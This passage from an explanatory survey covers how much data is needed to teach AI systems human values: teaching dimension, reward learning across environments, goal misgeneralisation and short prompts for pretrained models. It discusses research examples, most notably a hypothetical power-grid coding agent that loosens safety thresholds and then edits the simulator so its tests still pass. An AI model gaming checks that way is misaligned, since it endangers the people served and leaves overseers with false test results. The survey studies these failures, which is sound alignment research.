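The Gaussian kernel, a popular and more flexible choice, corresponds to infinitely many features, and no finite set of examples can teach its boundary exactly. Kumar and colleagues show that if a small average error ε is acceptable and the data are spread smoothly enough, a teacher needs at most d raised to a power of order log²(1/ε) examples. The exponent is constant for a fixed ε, but it becomes four times as large when ε is tightened from 0.1 to 0.01. A better teacher might need fewer examples.

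### What the learner assumes before the lesson

The number of examples needed also depends on how the learner chooses among the candidates that remain. In *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, Liu and Zhu (2015) worked out the teaching dimension for common methods such as support vector machines and logistic regression. These methods have a regulariser, a term that favours small weights, so they settle on one answer even when many fit the data. A teacher can give such a learner the right decision boundary with one example, or with two if the boundary need not pass through the origin, regardless of the number of weights.

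The garden example shows how this can happen. If the owner's limit could be any number, not just a whole one, a learner that keeps every limit consistent with the walks it has seen could not identify the right one from any finite number of walks. But a learner that always guesses the midpoint between the longest accepted detour and the shortest refused one could learn the limit exactly from two walks.

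One example can convey 5,050 weights, without the growth shown in the table, because the teacher in this setting may construct any example. The example that works has 5,050 feature values in the same proportions as the weights, so a teacher who could write it could simply send the weights. Real choices rarely differ in thousands of respects in exactly those proportions.

Liu and Zhu also show how the regulariser, which acts as a prior belief, affects the number of examples needed. When the teacher wants to convey the exact weights to a support vector machine, doubling the regulariser's strength roughly doubles the number of examples, because they have to outweigh it. But the regulariser also determines whatever the examples leave undetermined. If it covers r of the d directions in which the weights can vary, the minimum is d − r + 1 examples. With 5,050 weights, of which it covers 5,000,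 the minimum is 51.

A learner that correctly assumes most weights are zero can save even more. Suppose only 20 of the 5,050 weights differ from zero. By the counting argument, identifying those 20 takes about 185 yes-or-no answers, and specifying each of them to ten bits takes another 200. Specifying all 5,050 weights to the same precision would take 50,500. A long list of possible interactions is therefore manageable if the learner knows that few of them matter.

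### Can the features be learned?

Researchers who use linear rewards know that listing every relevant feature in advance is impossible for most real-world tasks, as Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) say in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. In their approach, a neural network learns each feature from a person's input, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. Each feature can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the raw state, so linearity restricts only the last step. Learning the whole reward directly from raw data instead takes a large and varied set of demonstrations, because many different functions explain the same behaviour.

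In Bobu and colleagues' main example, a robot arm carries a cup past a laptop. A person teaches the feature "close to the laptop" with a "feature trace". They hold the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and move it away until the distance feels comfortable. The method assumes that the feature gets weaker along the way. A trace of 100 recorded positions gives 4,950 ordered pairs for training the network, although all of them follow from the 99 pairs of neighbouring positions. Once the robot has its features, a few demonstrations are enough to teach how much each one matters.

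The robot can also detect that a feature is missing. When someone pushes the arm during a task, the robot calculates the most efficient push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows. If the actual push was far less efficient, the person was probably trying to change something the robot has no feature for, so the robot asks for traces of it.

In experiments with a real seven-jointed robot arm, the learned features closely resembled the intended ones, and the resulting rewards usually generalised better than those learned by a network trained on raw positions. The results were less clear when novices taught the features in an online simulator.

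This works well for a robot arm, and it largely answers the objection that a fixed, hand-written list will always be too short. But it requires more data, since each feature takes several traces on top of the demonstrations. The person also has to be able to express the feature. They can show what "close to the laptop" means by moving the arm, but it is hard to think of a movement that would show what fairness means. A pretrained language model might already have such features, which would reduce the data needed.

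The method for detecting gaps can also fail. Suppose every laptop the robot has seen stands on a red mat, and the robot already has a feature for red mats. A push away from the laptop then looks like an efficient way to avoid the mat, so the robot does not detect that it lacks a feature for laptops. It can detect the gap only when a laptop appears without a mat.

When a gap remains, the teaching risk defined by Haug and colleagues measures how much harm it can do. With the true weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the risk is the most that the true reward can change when the features change by one unit in a way the learner can't see. If the learner simply lacks some features, this is the square root of the sum of their squared weights. With 100 equally important features, missing one gives a risk of 0.1 and missing 25 gives 0.5. In their example, five cells in a row are worth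 −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can see only whether it is in the middle one, so the risk is 1, the maximum. The optimal teacher walks to the right-hand end and stays near it, but walking to the left-hand end looks the same to this learner, so a perfect demonstration can lead to the worst possible behaviour. A teacher who moves back and forth between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour gives a safer lesson. In their larger grids, learners with a fairly high risk often performed well, so the risk describes the worst case more than the typical one.

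### When outcomes have nothing in common

If human values were a weighted sum of a few known features, they would have about as much structure as values could have. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the opposite extreme, where knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other.

In their model, a designer has a true reward over outcomes, which are complete histories of what happens. The designer gives an AI a proxy reward, which might come from code, human comparisons or written principles. The AI knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest proxy score. They call such a reward consequentialist because it depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it.

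Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company can fix any failure it identifies, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

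They define catastrophe by comparing two uninformed agents. A robot with a random, untrained policy falls over and does no harm. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, which is likely to be a disaster. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold t set between these two cases. Marklund and colleagues prove that, to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

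(1/p) × [ t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)) ].

The baseline b is the average true value of what the random goal produces, plus half the standard deviation of that value. The bracket is the information needed to raise the chance of a good result from b to t. The other factor depends on the attainability p, which is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the outcome with the highest chance.

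A toy version of the proof shows where the two factors come from.

1. Each outcome is safe with probability b, independently of the others, and attainable with probability p. Let p be one in a million.
2. This is equivalent to sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups and letting the world pick one group. The AI can attain only the outcomes in that group.
3. The designer writes the proxy before knowing which group the world will pick. The AI will choose the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group, so the proxy in effect names one favourite in each of the million groups.
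4. If the proxy contained no information, each favourite would be safe with probability b. Raising that probability to t takes at least as many bits per group as the bracket gives.
5. Because the outcomes are independent, information about one group is no help with another. The total is therefore a million times the bracket.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the bracket is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits. This is about 16,000 times the most that Brown and Niekum's 17 demonstrations could hold. But 2.33 million bits is only 291 kilobytes, less than many photographs. If every yes-or-no answer supplied a full bit, a hundred people answering once a second could provide that much in about six and a half hours.

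The result depends heavily on the inputs, above all on attainability.

| Threshold | Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 291 bytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in a million | 92 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 705 kilobytes |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 26 kilobytes |

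Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger total. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe plan would need millions or billions of outcomes. The baseline would have to be about 1 in 2^(16 trillion) for the bracket alone to reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5. Safe outcomes may be that rare among random strings of data, because almost all such strings are noise. But a short rule that excludes noise would then convey much of what the designer wants, and the theorem does not allow for such a rule.

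This is because the theorem assumes that outcomes are independent, so an AI that learns a blackout at 3:00 is bad learns nothing about a blackout at 3:01. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem, in which they divide the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and different cells are independent, so one lesson about a blackout covers every outcome in its cell. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that the AI can reach some outcome in the cell.

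They argue that this would hardly help in the power-grid example, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If the AI can't reach one outcome in a cell, it probably can't reach the others either, so p stays tiny. That seems too strong for broad cells. An AI that can't produce one exact log file may still be able, in nearly every environment, to produce some log file from a year without blackouts. If it can do so with probability 0.9, the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.6 bits.

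The number of independent parts in the designer's values also limits how much data is needed to describe them. If there are 1,000 independent kinds of outcome and each is either safe or unsafe, 1,000 yes-or-no answers describe those values completely, however low the attainability. The lower bound can therefore be enormous only if values have an enormous number of independent parts. With a linear reward like those in Brown and Niekum's grids, 80 bits determine the value of every outcome.

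The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the AI learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI that keeps asking about outcomes it is unsure of would reduce the burden. In the toy version, 2.33 bits could be enough instead of 2.33 million if the designer could wait until the group was determined.

Finally, the AI in the theorem maximises its proxy without restraint. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an AI that stays close enough to harmless, uninformed behaviour can improve on it using any proxy that contains some information, however little.

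### Many objectives and many people

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, reaches a similar warning with a different model. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each of which gives every possible state a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages. They finish when, with high probability, any two of them expect nearly the same score on every objective, to within ε. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, this takes at least on the order of

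M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, whatever method of communication the agents use. Twice as many objectives double the cost, and twice as many agents quadruple it. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles it.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable". But for one person and one AI, the work required grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, so the conclusion follows only if that number is astronomical, for example if every state of a complicated world needs its own objective.

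The agents in this model are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and communicate without noise, so agreement between real people and machines should be harder. But the objectives and starting beliefs are the hardest that Nayebi could construct. The bound shows that some sets of objectives require this much communication, and human values may not be one of them. If agreement about honesty also settled many questions about privacy, for example, less communication might be enough.

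For a narrower class of methods, Nayebi proves a larger bound, M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), where D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. D can be exponentially large in a realistic task, though a small ν offsets some of this. Nayebi also constructs methods that reach agreement, and recommends finding a small set of values that people can agree on and concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety.

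### Do values follow from one another?

None of these bounds shows which case human values belong to. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the underlying difficulty the value generalisation problem. People care about far more than their behaviour ever reveals. De Font-Reaulx, for example, values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had to run away from one. An AI that learns from behaviour has to predict such values from a limited sample, and this gets harder as AI becomes more capable and can bring about more outcomes that nobody has faced. Spotify can use statistics on its many listeners to predict musical taste, but there are no such data for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

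De Font-Reaulx's answer is that many values are means to other ends. In the main example, Miriam wants a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. An AI that knows she wants to avoid the flu, and that she believes the vaccine helps, can predict that she will want the vaccine. It can also reason backwards from her vaccination to her wish to avoid the flu. In a simplified formula, the value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself plus, for each more basic concern that it affects,

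(value if the concern is met − value if it is not) × (change in the probability that it is met).

Suppose avoiding the flu is worth 100 to Miriam, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 15% to 5%. The vaccine is then worth 10 to her. If she came to believe that a new nasal spray would cut the risk to 1%, the AI could calculate that the spray is worth 14 to her without seeing her choose one. A standard inverse reinforcement learner that watches her get vaccinated might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then predict that she would want the vaccine even if she were already immune.

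The formula is again a weighted sum. The weights come from Miriam's basic concerns, and the features are changes in probability, which the AI can estimate from her beliefs about cause and effect. If people have few basic concerns, a few weights could cover outcomes that no one has demonstrated, including new technologies and disasters.

De Font-Reaulx therefore rejects the view that human values are irreducibly complex. The paper cites neuroscientific evidence that people compute expected values in a common currency. It also points out that people easily predict each other's values, even those of strangers. For example, De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is sure that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom.

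Scorpions are an easy case, however, because nearly everyone shares the concern and nothing weighs against it. Harder cases depend on how concerns trade off. To predict whether Miriam would accept two days of a sore arm, the AI has to know how much she minds that compared with the flu, and it can't learn this from knowledge of cause and effect. The argument also leaves open how many basic concerns there are. De Font-Reaulx's own list of things people value includes burgers, free speech, the preservation of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and it is not obvious that these all serve a few common ends. Some concerns also interact, as music and the baby's nap do, and each interaction needs its own term.

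People may also predict one another so well because they already share most of their basic concerns. This would explain why a person needs few examples to understand a stranger, but a machine would have to acquire those concerns. False beliefs are a separate difficulty. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if that person would stop if they knew the health risks, and leaves the question open.

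### What evidence is there?

The dispute is over how much structure human values have, which can be measured by the number of bits it takes to describe what a person values. At 10 bits per weight, eight features take 80 bits, and 100 features with all their pairs take about 50,000. A million independent kinds of outcome, each either safe or unsafe, could take a million bits. The theorems are consistent because each assumes a certain amount of structure and derives how much data is needed.

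There is little direct evidence about how much structure human values have. The simulated grids can't test linearity, because the researchers built it into the rewards. The experiments by Bobu and colleagues show that a few learned features are enough for the narrow task of moving a cup around a table. A single score per model comes close to fitting the chatbot votes that Xing analysed. This shows that people's judgements are fairly orderly, but not how many features of an answer they depend on. People's success at predicting each other is the broadest evidence for structure, though the examples are mostly dislikes that nearly everyone shares.

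Evidence is weaker for the opposite extreme, that the value of each outcome is independent of the others. Marklund and colleagues cite many cases in which an AI exploited a gap in its objective, which shows that designers leave things out. But they also note that most of these cases were benign and that designers could usually fix the objective, which is hard to reconcile with a need for billions of independent corrections. Taken literally, independence is false, since nobody who dislikes a blackout at 3:00 is indifferent to one at 3:01.

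Human values therefore probably need many more weights than the eight in the grids, but far less information than independent outcomes would require. That leaves a range from thousands of bits to many millions. None of these studies measures how many features are needed to predict people's judgements about situations unlike any in the data.

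## Does a reward learned in one environment hold in another?

Suppose the garden has one flower bed, and the owner goes round it even though this adds 4 steps. A limit of 5 steps explains this walk as well as a limit of 1,000 does, and a robot that learned either one would behave perfectly in this garden. In a second garden, where the detour adds 50 steps, a robot with a limit of 5 walks through the flowers and a robot with a limit of 1,000 goes round. If the owner's true limit is 1,000, the first robot causes a net loss equivalent to 950 steps on every trip. If the true limit is 5, the second robot's net loss is 45 steps per trip.

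This restriction applies to the efficient-teaching results. A teaching set leads the learner to a reward in the behavioural equivalence class, which is defined for one environment. Brown and Niekum found a regret of 0.001 after 17 demonstrated moves, but they tested the learner in the same grid they used to teach it. A proof of zero regret likewise applies only to that grid.

An owner who sometimes errs reveals a little more. At a sensitivity of 1 per step, an owner with a limit of 5 skips the 4-step detour about 27% of the time, and the robot would notice that within a few walks. But an owner with a limit of 50 skips it about once in 10²⁰ walks, so in practice the robot still can't tell a limit of 50 from a limit of 1,000.

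### What two rewards must share to agree everywhere

Amin and colleagues study a setting where each task adds a known bonus or penalty to every state's hidden reward and can also change what the actions do. They prove that two hidden rewards lead to the same optimal policies in all such tasks only if the rewards differ by the same constant in every state.

Adding a constant to a reward is harmless because it changes the value of every policy by the same amount. A task can expose any other difference between two rewards if it adds bonuses that cancel one of them. Suppose one reward values the lawn at 0 and the flower bed at −5, and another values them at 0 and −1,000. A bonus of 1,000 for standing on the bed cancels the second reward, so everything is worth 0 and any behaviour is optimal. Under the first reward, the bed is now worth 995, so for someone on the lawn who can either stay there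 or move to the bed for good, the only optimal choice is to move.

Because the size of the bonuses is known, the hidden rewards can be measured against them. Without the bonuses, doubling every hidden reward would not change behavior.

Agreement in every environment is therefore a much stricter requirement than agreement in one garden. Amin and colleagues meet it with very few demonstrations, but only when the learner can design the tasks. They also study a learner that can choose the bonuses but has to stay in one environment. This learner cannot find out the value of anything that stays the same under every policy. If every route through the garden covers the same stretch of gravel, no bonus will reveal how the owner values gravel. They score an environment by how much its policies differ in every direction, and their bound on the error in the learned reward is inversely proportional to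 that score.

### The same lesson on slippery and firm ground

The two gardens differed in their layout, but Skalse and Abate show that the problem can be worse when only the effects of the actions change. Their example is a grid that wraps round at the edges. In training the ground is slippery, so a robot that tries to move right lands directly to the right, diagonally up to the right or diagonally down to the right, each a third of the time. The other three moves slip in the same way. After training the ground is firm, and every move takes the robot where it aims.

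The reward depends on where each step lands. These two rewards have the property they describe:

| Where the step lands | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Directly right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Directly left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Directly up or down | 0 | 0 |

On slippery ground, trying to move right earns 1 on average under A. Under B it earns (−1 + 2 + 2)/3, which is also 1. Trying to move left earns −1 under both, and trying to move up or down earns 0 under both. Because these averages match, no amount of behaviour on slippery ground can show whether the teacher's reward is A or B. On firm ground, A rewards moving right and B rewards moving left, so a robot that learned the wrong one does the opposite of what its teacher wants.

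Skalse and Abate prove that if actions have different effects after training, even in one state, some pair of rewards that fit the training behaviour equally well are as far apart as the paper's measure allows in the new environment. The same is true if the robot weighs the future differently from the person it watched. The theorem covers people who act optimally and people who are noisily rational. In their earlier paper, they note that the reward for a step that never happens in training can be any number.

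These theorems allow any reward, and restricting the family of rewards may exclude such pairs. For example, Rewards A and B depend on the direction of each step, so a learner that assumes rewards attach to cells would never consider them. That assumption doesn't help the robot in the garden, where the reward is just a weighted sum of steps and trampled flowers and the owner's limit is still unknown.

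### How many environments are enough?

If one environment does not determine the reward, the natural remedy is to watch people in several. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) works out when two environments are enough. Its experts pursue the same reward but also value variety in their actions, so how often they choose each action gives information about the reward. The learner sees each expert's complete policy, including those frequencies.

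With one expert, the learner can assign any long-run value to each state and still find a reward that explains the policy. In a grid of 100 cells, this leaves 100 numbers free. A second expert, in an environment where the actions work differently, adds another 100 unknowns, but the same reward must explain both policies. With four actions per cell, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is determined, up to a constant, exactly when these equations leave only one number free.

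This condition is often easy to meet. It held in all 100 randomly generated tests, which had 18 states and five actions. It also held on a 100-cell grid where moves went to a random neighbouring cell 40% of the time for one expert and 20% for the other. Two experts in the same grid who differed only in how much they discounted the future also met it. Two demonstrations can therefore convey a whole reward, if each demonstration is a complete policy.

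However, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward if the environment contains anything that changes by itself, such as the weather. An owner who takes an umbrella on wet days shows that they dislike getting wet. Their behavior can't show whether they are glad of the rain, because nothing they do can bring rain or stop it.

Rolland and colleagues point out that an agent may not need to know the exact reward. They prove that a reward fitted to two environments carries over to a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would give no new information about the reward. They tested this on a grid with 400 states where wind pushes the agent around. The experts' behavior never determined the reward uniquely, but after four experts, each facing a different wind pattern, a fifth added no information. An agent trained on the recovered reward then behaved optimally under a wind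 pattern that no expert had faced. They suspect that the number four is related to how many directions the wind can take.

Knowing which features the reward depends on helps further. In a model of a firm that invests under changing market conditions, again with 400 states, two experts were far from enough to identify a general reward. When the learner knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same two experts were enough to identify all three weights exactly. The gain comes from restricting the reward to a small linear family, and it depends on the true reward belonging to that family.

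All of this assumes that the learner sees each expert's exact probabilities. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of how much can go wrong with a finite sample. The example has a good state, worth 1, and a bad state, worth 0. In the first environment, people end up in the bad state 75% of the time whatever they do. In the second, they end up there 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad state raises this probability by a small amount β.

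The condition for two experts holds for any β above zero. But when β is 0.01, someone who wants to be in the good state takes the harmful action 49.8% of the time, and someone who wants the reverse takes it 50.2% of the time. A learner needs more than 130,000 observed choices in that state to tell these people apart with 95% confidence. With fewer, it may well infer the opposite of the true reward, which fits both experts' choices almost perfectly. In a third environment, where an action in the good state decides whether to stay there, a robot with the inferred reward leaves it whenever it can.

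Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle that measures how different two environments are. If at least two experts act in environments that differ enough, a reward that nearly fits all the experts also works nearly as well as the true one under any other dynamics. With only one expert, the reward carries over to small changes in the dynamics.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume bounded rewards, which is why their result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's, in which any change at all can reverse the meaning of a reward. If the ground in the grid were slippery only 1% of the time, reward B could imitate reward A in training only if its value for a diagonal step to the right rose from 2 to 299. The smaller the change in the dynamics, the more extreme a reward has to be for the change to reverse its meaning, so a cap on the size of rewards makes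 small changes safe but helps much less with large ones.

### Choosing what to teach, and where

Larian and colleagues study teaching across several environments that share the same features and weights. The teacher can give demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, corrections (a better version of a route the robot took) and emergency stops.

Their first theorem concerns a teacher who can give unlimited feedback of every kind, including a ranking of all possible routes, but only in one environment. If a second environment contains trade-offs missing from the first, some wrong reward fits all of that feedback but fails in the second environment.

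Suppose the first garden has no pond. Routes there give no information about ponds, so the weight on ponds can be any number. In the second garden, wading through a pond saves 10 steps. If the owner minds wading as much as 50 extra steps, going round is better by 40. A reward that understates this penalty by more than 40 steps fits everything the owner could show in the first garden, but it makes the robot wade in the second.

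The same theorem applies to the flower bed, even though both gardens have steps and flowers. In the first garden the only trade-off is 4 steps for one bed, and in the second it is 50 steps for one bed. So even when the right features are listed, the environments also have to vary how those features trade off.

Larian and colleagues drew 200 random layouts of six cells with two colours and worked out which rewards were consistent with the complete optimal policy in each. Even with this maximum amount of teaching, some layouts left a narrow range of possible rewards and others a wide one. They also show a pair of layouts in which teaching in the first is enough for both, while teaching in the second leaves open rewards that fail in the first.

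The kind of feedback also matters. When feedback is scarce, demonstrations teach more than comparisons, as they did on the small two-feature grid. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards, as long as they add at least one ranking that the demonstrations don't imply. A demonstration shows only that the best route beats the others from the same starting point, not which of two bad routes is worse. The robot doesn't need that ranking in the garden where its owner taught it, but would need it if the best path were closed and it had to choose between the flower bed and the vegetable patch.

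Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching, extends SCOT to many environments. It first collects every inequality that any piece of feedback could produce in any training environment. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new inequalities, until the chosen environments can supply all of them. Finally, it picks pieces of feedback inside those environments in the same greedy way.

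They tested it in two worlds, a 6×6 grid and a grid with lava and four features. In each world they generated 50 environments with the same reward but different layouts, and held back 10 for testing. They compared it with a teacher who gave the same amount of feedback but spread it at random. They repeated the procedure ten times with new random choices.

In the grid world, the algorithm's lessons led to zero regret in the held-out environments for all four kinds of feedback, and in the lava world regret was close to zero. Random teaching did worse throughout. In the lava layouts that Larian and colleagues map individually, the algorithm's lessons left an average regret of 0.188 with emergency stops and none with the other three kinds of feedback. A stop provides information only about the features along the route that the person interrupted.

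The table gives the average number of different environments that each teacher used.

| Feedback | Grid world, algorithm | Grid world, random | Lava world, algorithm | Lava world, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The random teacher used slightly more environments than the algorithm and still taught less, so variety alone doesn't explain the difference. The results depended on whether the chosen environments contained the missing trade-offs. If the random teacher drew from the 40 training environments with equal chances, reaching 5.2 different ones implies only five or six demonstrations. The algorithm had the same budget, so in the grid world about half a dozen demonstrated walks were enough to teach a reward that held in layouts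 the learner had never seen.

### Does variety solve the problem?

This is the best evidence so far for efficient teaching, because it answers the objection about transfer while still using few examples. How far the result generalizes depends on what the held-out environments had in common with the training ones.

Larian and colleagues generated the training and unseen environments by the same process, and they say that low regret in training is a principled guide to unseen environments only when this holds. Every lava layout is a new arrangement of the same four features. The lesson would not cover a layout with deep water, and the robot would treat the water as ordinary floor. The teacher in these tests made no mistakes, and they leave noisy human feedback to future work.

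When training lacks the relevant variety, an agent can keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for reaching a coin in a platform game, where the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had been equivalent in every training level, just as limits of 5 and 1,000 were in the first garden. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the agents ignored it less often.

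*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes another experiment, in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it had a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and collected penalties. It had learned to follow its partner, which in training had always meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

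These agents learned from rewards rather than demonstrations, so the experiments don't test the teaching theorems directly, but they do show that the ambiguity occurs in practice. The agents received the correct reward throughout a great many training attempts, yet learned a goal that only coincided with it during training. Adding a small amount of data that distinguished the two goals helped, which more of the same data would not have done.

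Choosing the right kind requires someone to anticipate the difference. That is easy for a coin at the end of a level but much harder for a system that can do things its teachers can't. For the learner, a gain in capability is a change in what actions do, which is the change that Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns. Steps that no person could take never occur in the demonstrations, so the demonstrations alone don't determine their rewards. The exception in Rolland and colleagues' results also matters here. It does no harm that a robot can't learn whether its owner likes rain, as long as the robot can't affect the rain. A machine that could affect it would need to learn the owner's preference, but records of human behaviour in a world where people can't control the weather would not show it.

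The learner can detect some of these gaps. Rolland and colleagues' condition for transferring a reward depends on the environments' dynamics and not on the reward, so a robot that knows the dynamics can check it before acting. The check is simpler with a linear reward. To test whether the inequalities it already has determine the new choice, the robot can use the linear program that SCOT uses to find redundant inequalities. After one 4-step detour, they don't determine the choice between 50 extra steps and the flower bed, so the robot can stop and ask the owner.

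This check works only for differences that the robot's features can express. Suppose a more capable robot can dig a tunnel under the bed. The tunnel adds no steps and tramples no flowers, so by the robot's two features it is better than any route the owner ever took. The inequalities determine the choice and the check passes, even though the robot will dig through the roots.

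## Does a pretrained language model need fewer examples?

The robot's features leave out roots, but gardening books explain that cutting a plant's roots kills it. A pretrained language model learns by predicting the next word across a vast amount of human writing, including gardening books, advice columns, court rulings and novels. It may therefore already be able to represent something close to human values, among very many other sets of values. The teacher would then only have to indicate which set they mean.

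This could save examples because the number a learner needs depends on what it believes beforehand. If the learner gives a candidate a probability of p, singling it out takes about log₂(1/p) well-chosen yes-or-no answers. A robot that considers all 101 limits equally likely needs about 6.7, which is why it asks up to seven questions. If the robot has instead read that owners' limits are nearly always 30, 40, 50 or 60 steps, it might give each of these a probability of 24% and split the remaining 4% among the other 97 limits. An owner whose limit is 60 would take a 45-step detour and a 55-step one, and after those two answers the robot is 93% sure of 60.

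An owner whose limit is 85 gives the same two answers, and the robot is just as sure that the limit is 60. Singling out 85 now takes about 11 answers instead of seven. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, pretraining that reduces the number of answers needed to teach some candidates increases the number needed for others. Pretraining lowers the number for the intended values only if the training text makes those values likely.

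### How short can a lesson be?

The best-known evidence that little data is enough comes from *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou and colleagues made a pretrained model good at following instructions by fine-tuning it (training it further) on 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which style of response to use.

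Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this into something measurable. A task consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at a score δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with the model's help:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : average score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }.

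The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program if it can call a pretrained model, but a very long one otherwise.

No procedure can compute this minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that work. Some contain a prompt, some contain examples that the program uses to fine-tune the model, and some contain a small set of extra weights. A program's length includes its code and any prompt, examples or weights, but not the model or standard software libraries.

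The programs use the model's predictions to compress the text they store. A word that the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The length of a stored lesson therefore measures how much of it the model could not have predicted, which is close to the quantity in the garden example.

| Model and task | Score without adaptation | Program length | Score with the program |
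|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, school mathematics | at most 29.6% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B, school mathematics | at most 29.6% | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B, English to French | 22.63 | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 |

The translation scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The third task was following instructions that software can check. Every model reached its best score on it with slightly more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes). At the shortest lengths, the best programs were mostly prompts.

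These numbers are small. Brown and Niekum's 17 demonstrations could hold up to 142 bits. About 30 times as much information was enough to take a model with 32 billion weights from failing most school mathematics problems to solving nearly three-quarters of them. The program lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist.

They don't conflict with Marklund and colleagues' lower bound, because that bound counts all the information in the proxy reward. If the proxy calls a pretrained model, any information about human values in the model's weights counts towards the total, so the designer's own contribution can be small.

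### What the small numbers measure

Raising the average score from 72.2% to 78.4% took about 275 times as many bits, and even the longest programs did not improve much on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that reaching the highest scores may take considerably more information. Earlier critics of the hypothesis had also observed that a few examples rarely bring a model to its best performance. Getting a fifth of the problems wrong may be acceptable in school mathematics, but with values, that fifth could include the cases that matter most. An average score doesn't show which cases the model gets wrong.

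The program's length also leaves out the work of finding it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many settings for each method, used full training sets, and scored the results against known answers. The finished program corresponds to an optimal teacher's lesson, and someone without the known answers couldn't tell which 4,358 bits to send.

A short prompt can also work on a trained model partly because earlier training has already taught it much of the task, so the prompt's length understates how much teaching the model needed in total. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, reached its best mathematics score of 58.4% only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the space needed to store all its weights at 16 bits each. After its developers trained it further, the same model reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference.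 The developers had included training data for the mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks in that stage, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

Finally, all three tasks test skills. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned" so that readers don't confuse their subject with AI safety. Their result shows that a short message can select a skill the model has learned from text, but it would take separate experiments to find out whether one can also select how the model behaves when its goals conflict with someone's interests.

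### From mathematics to conduct

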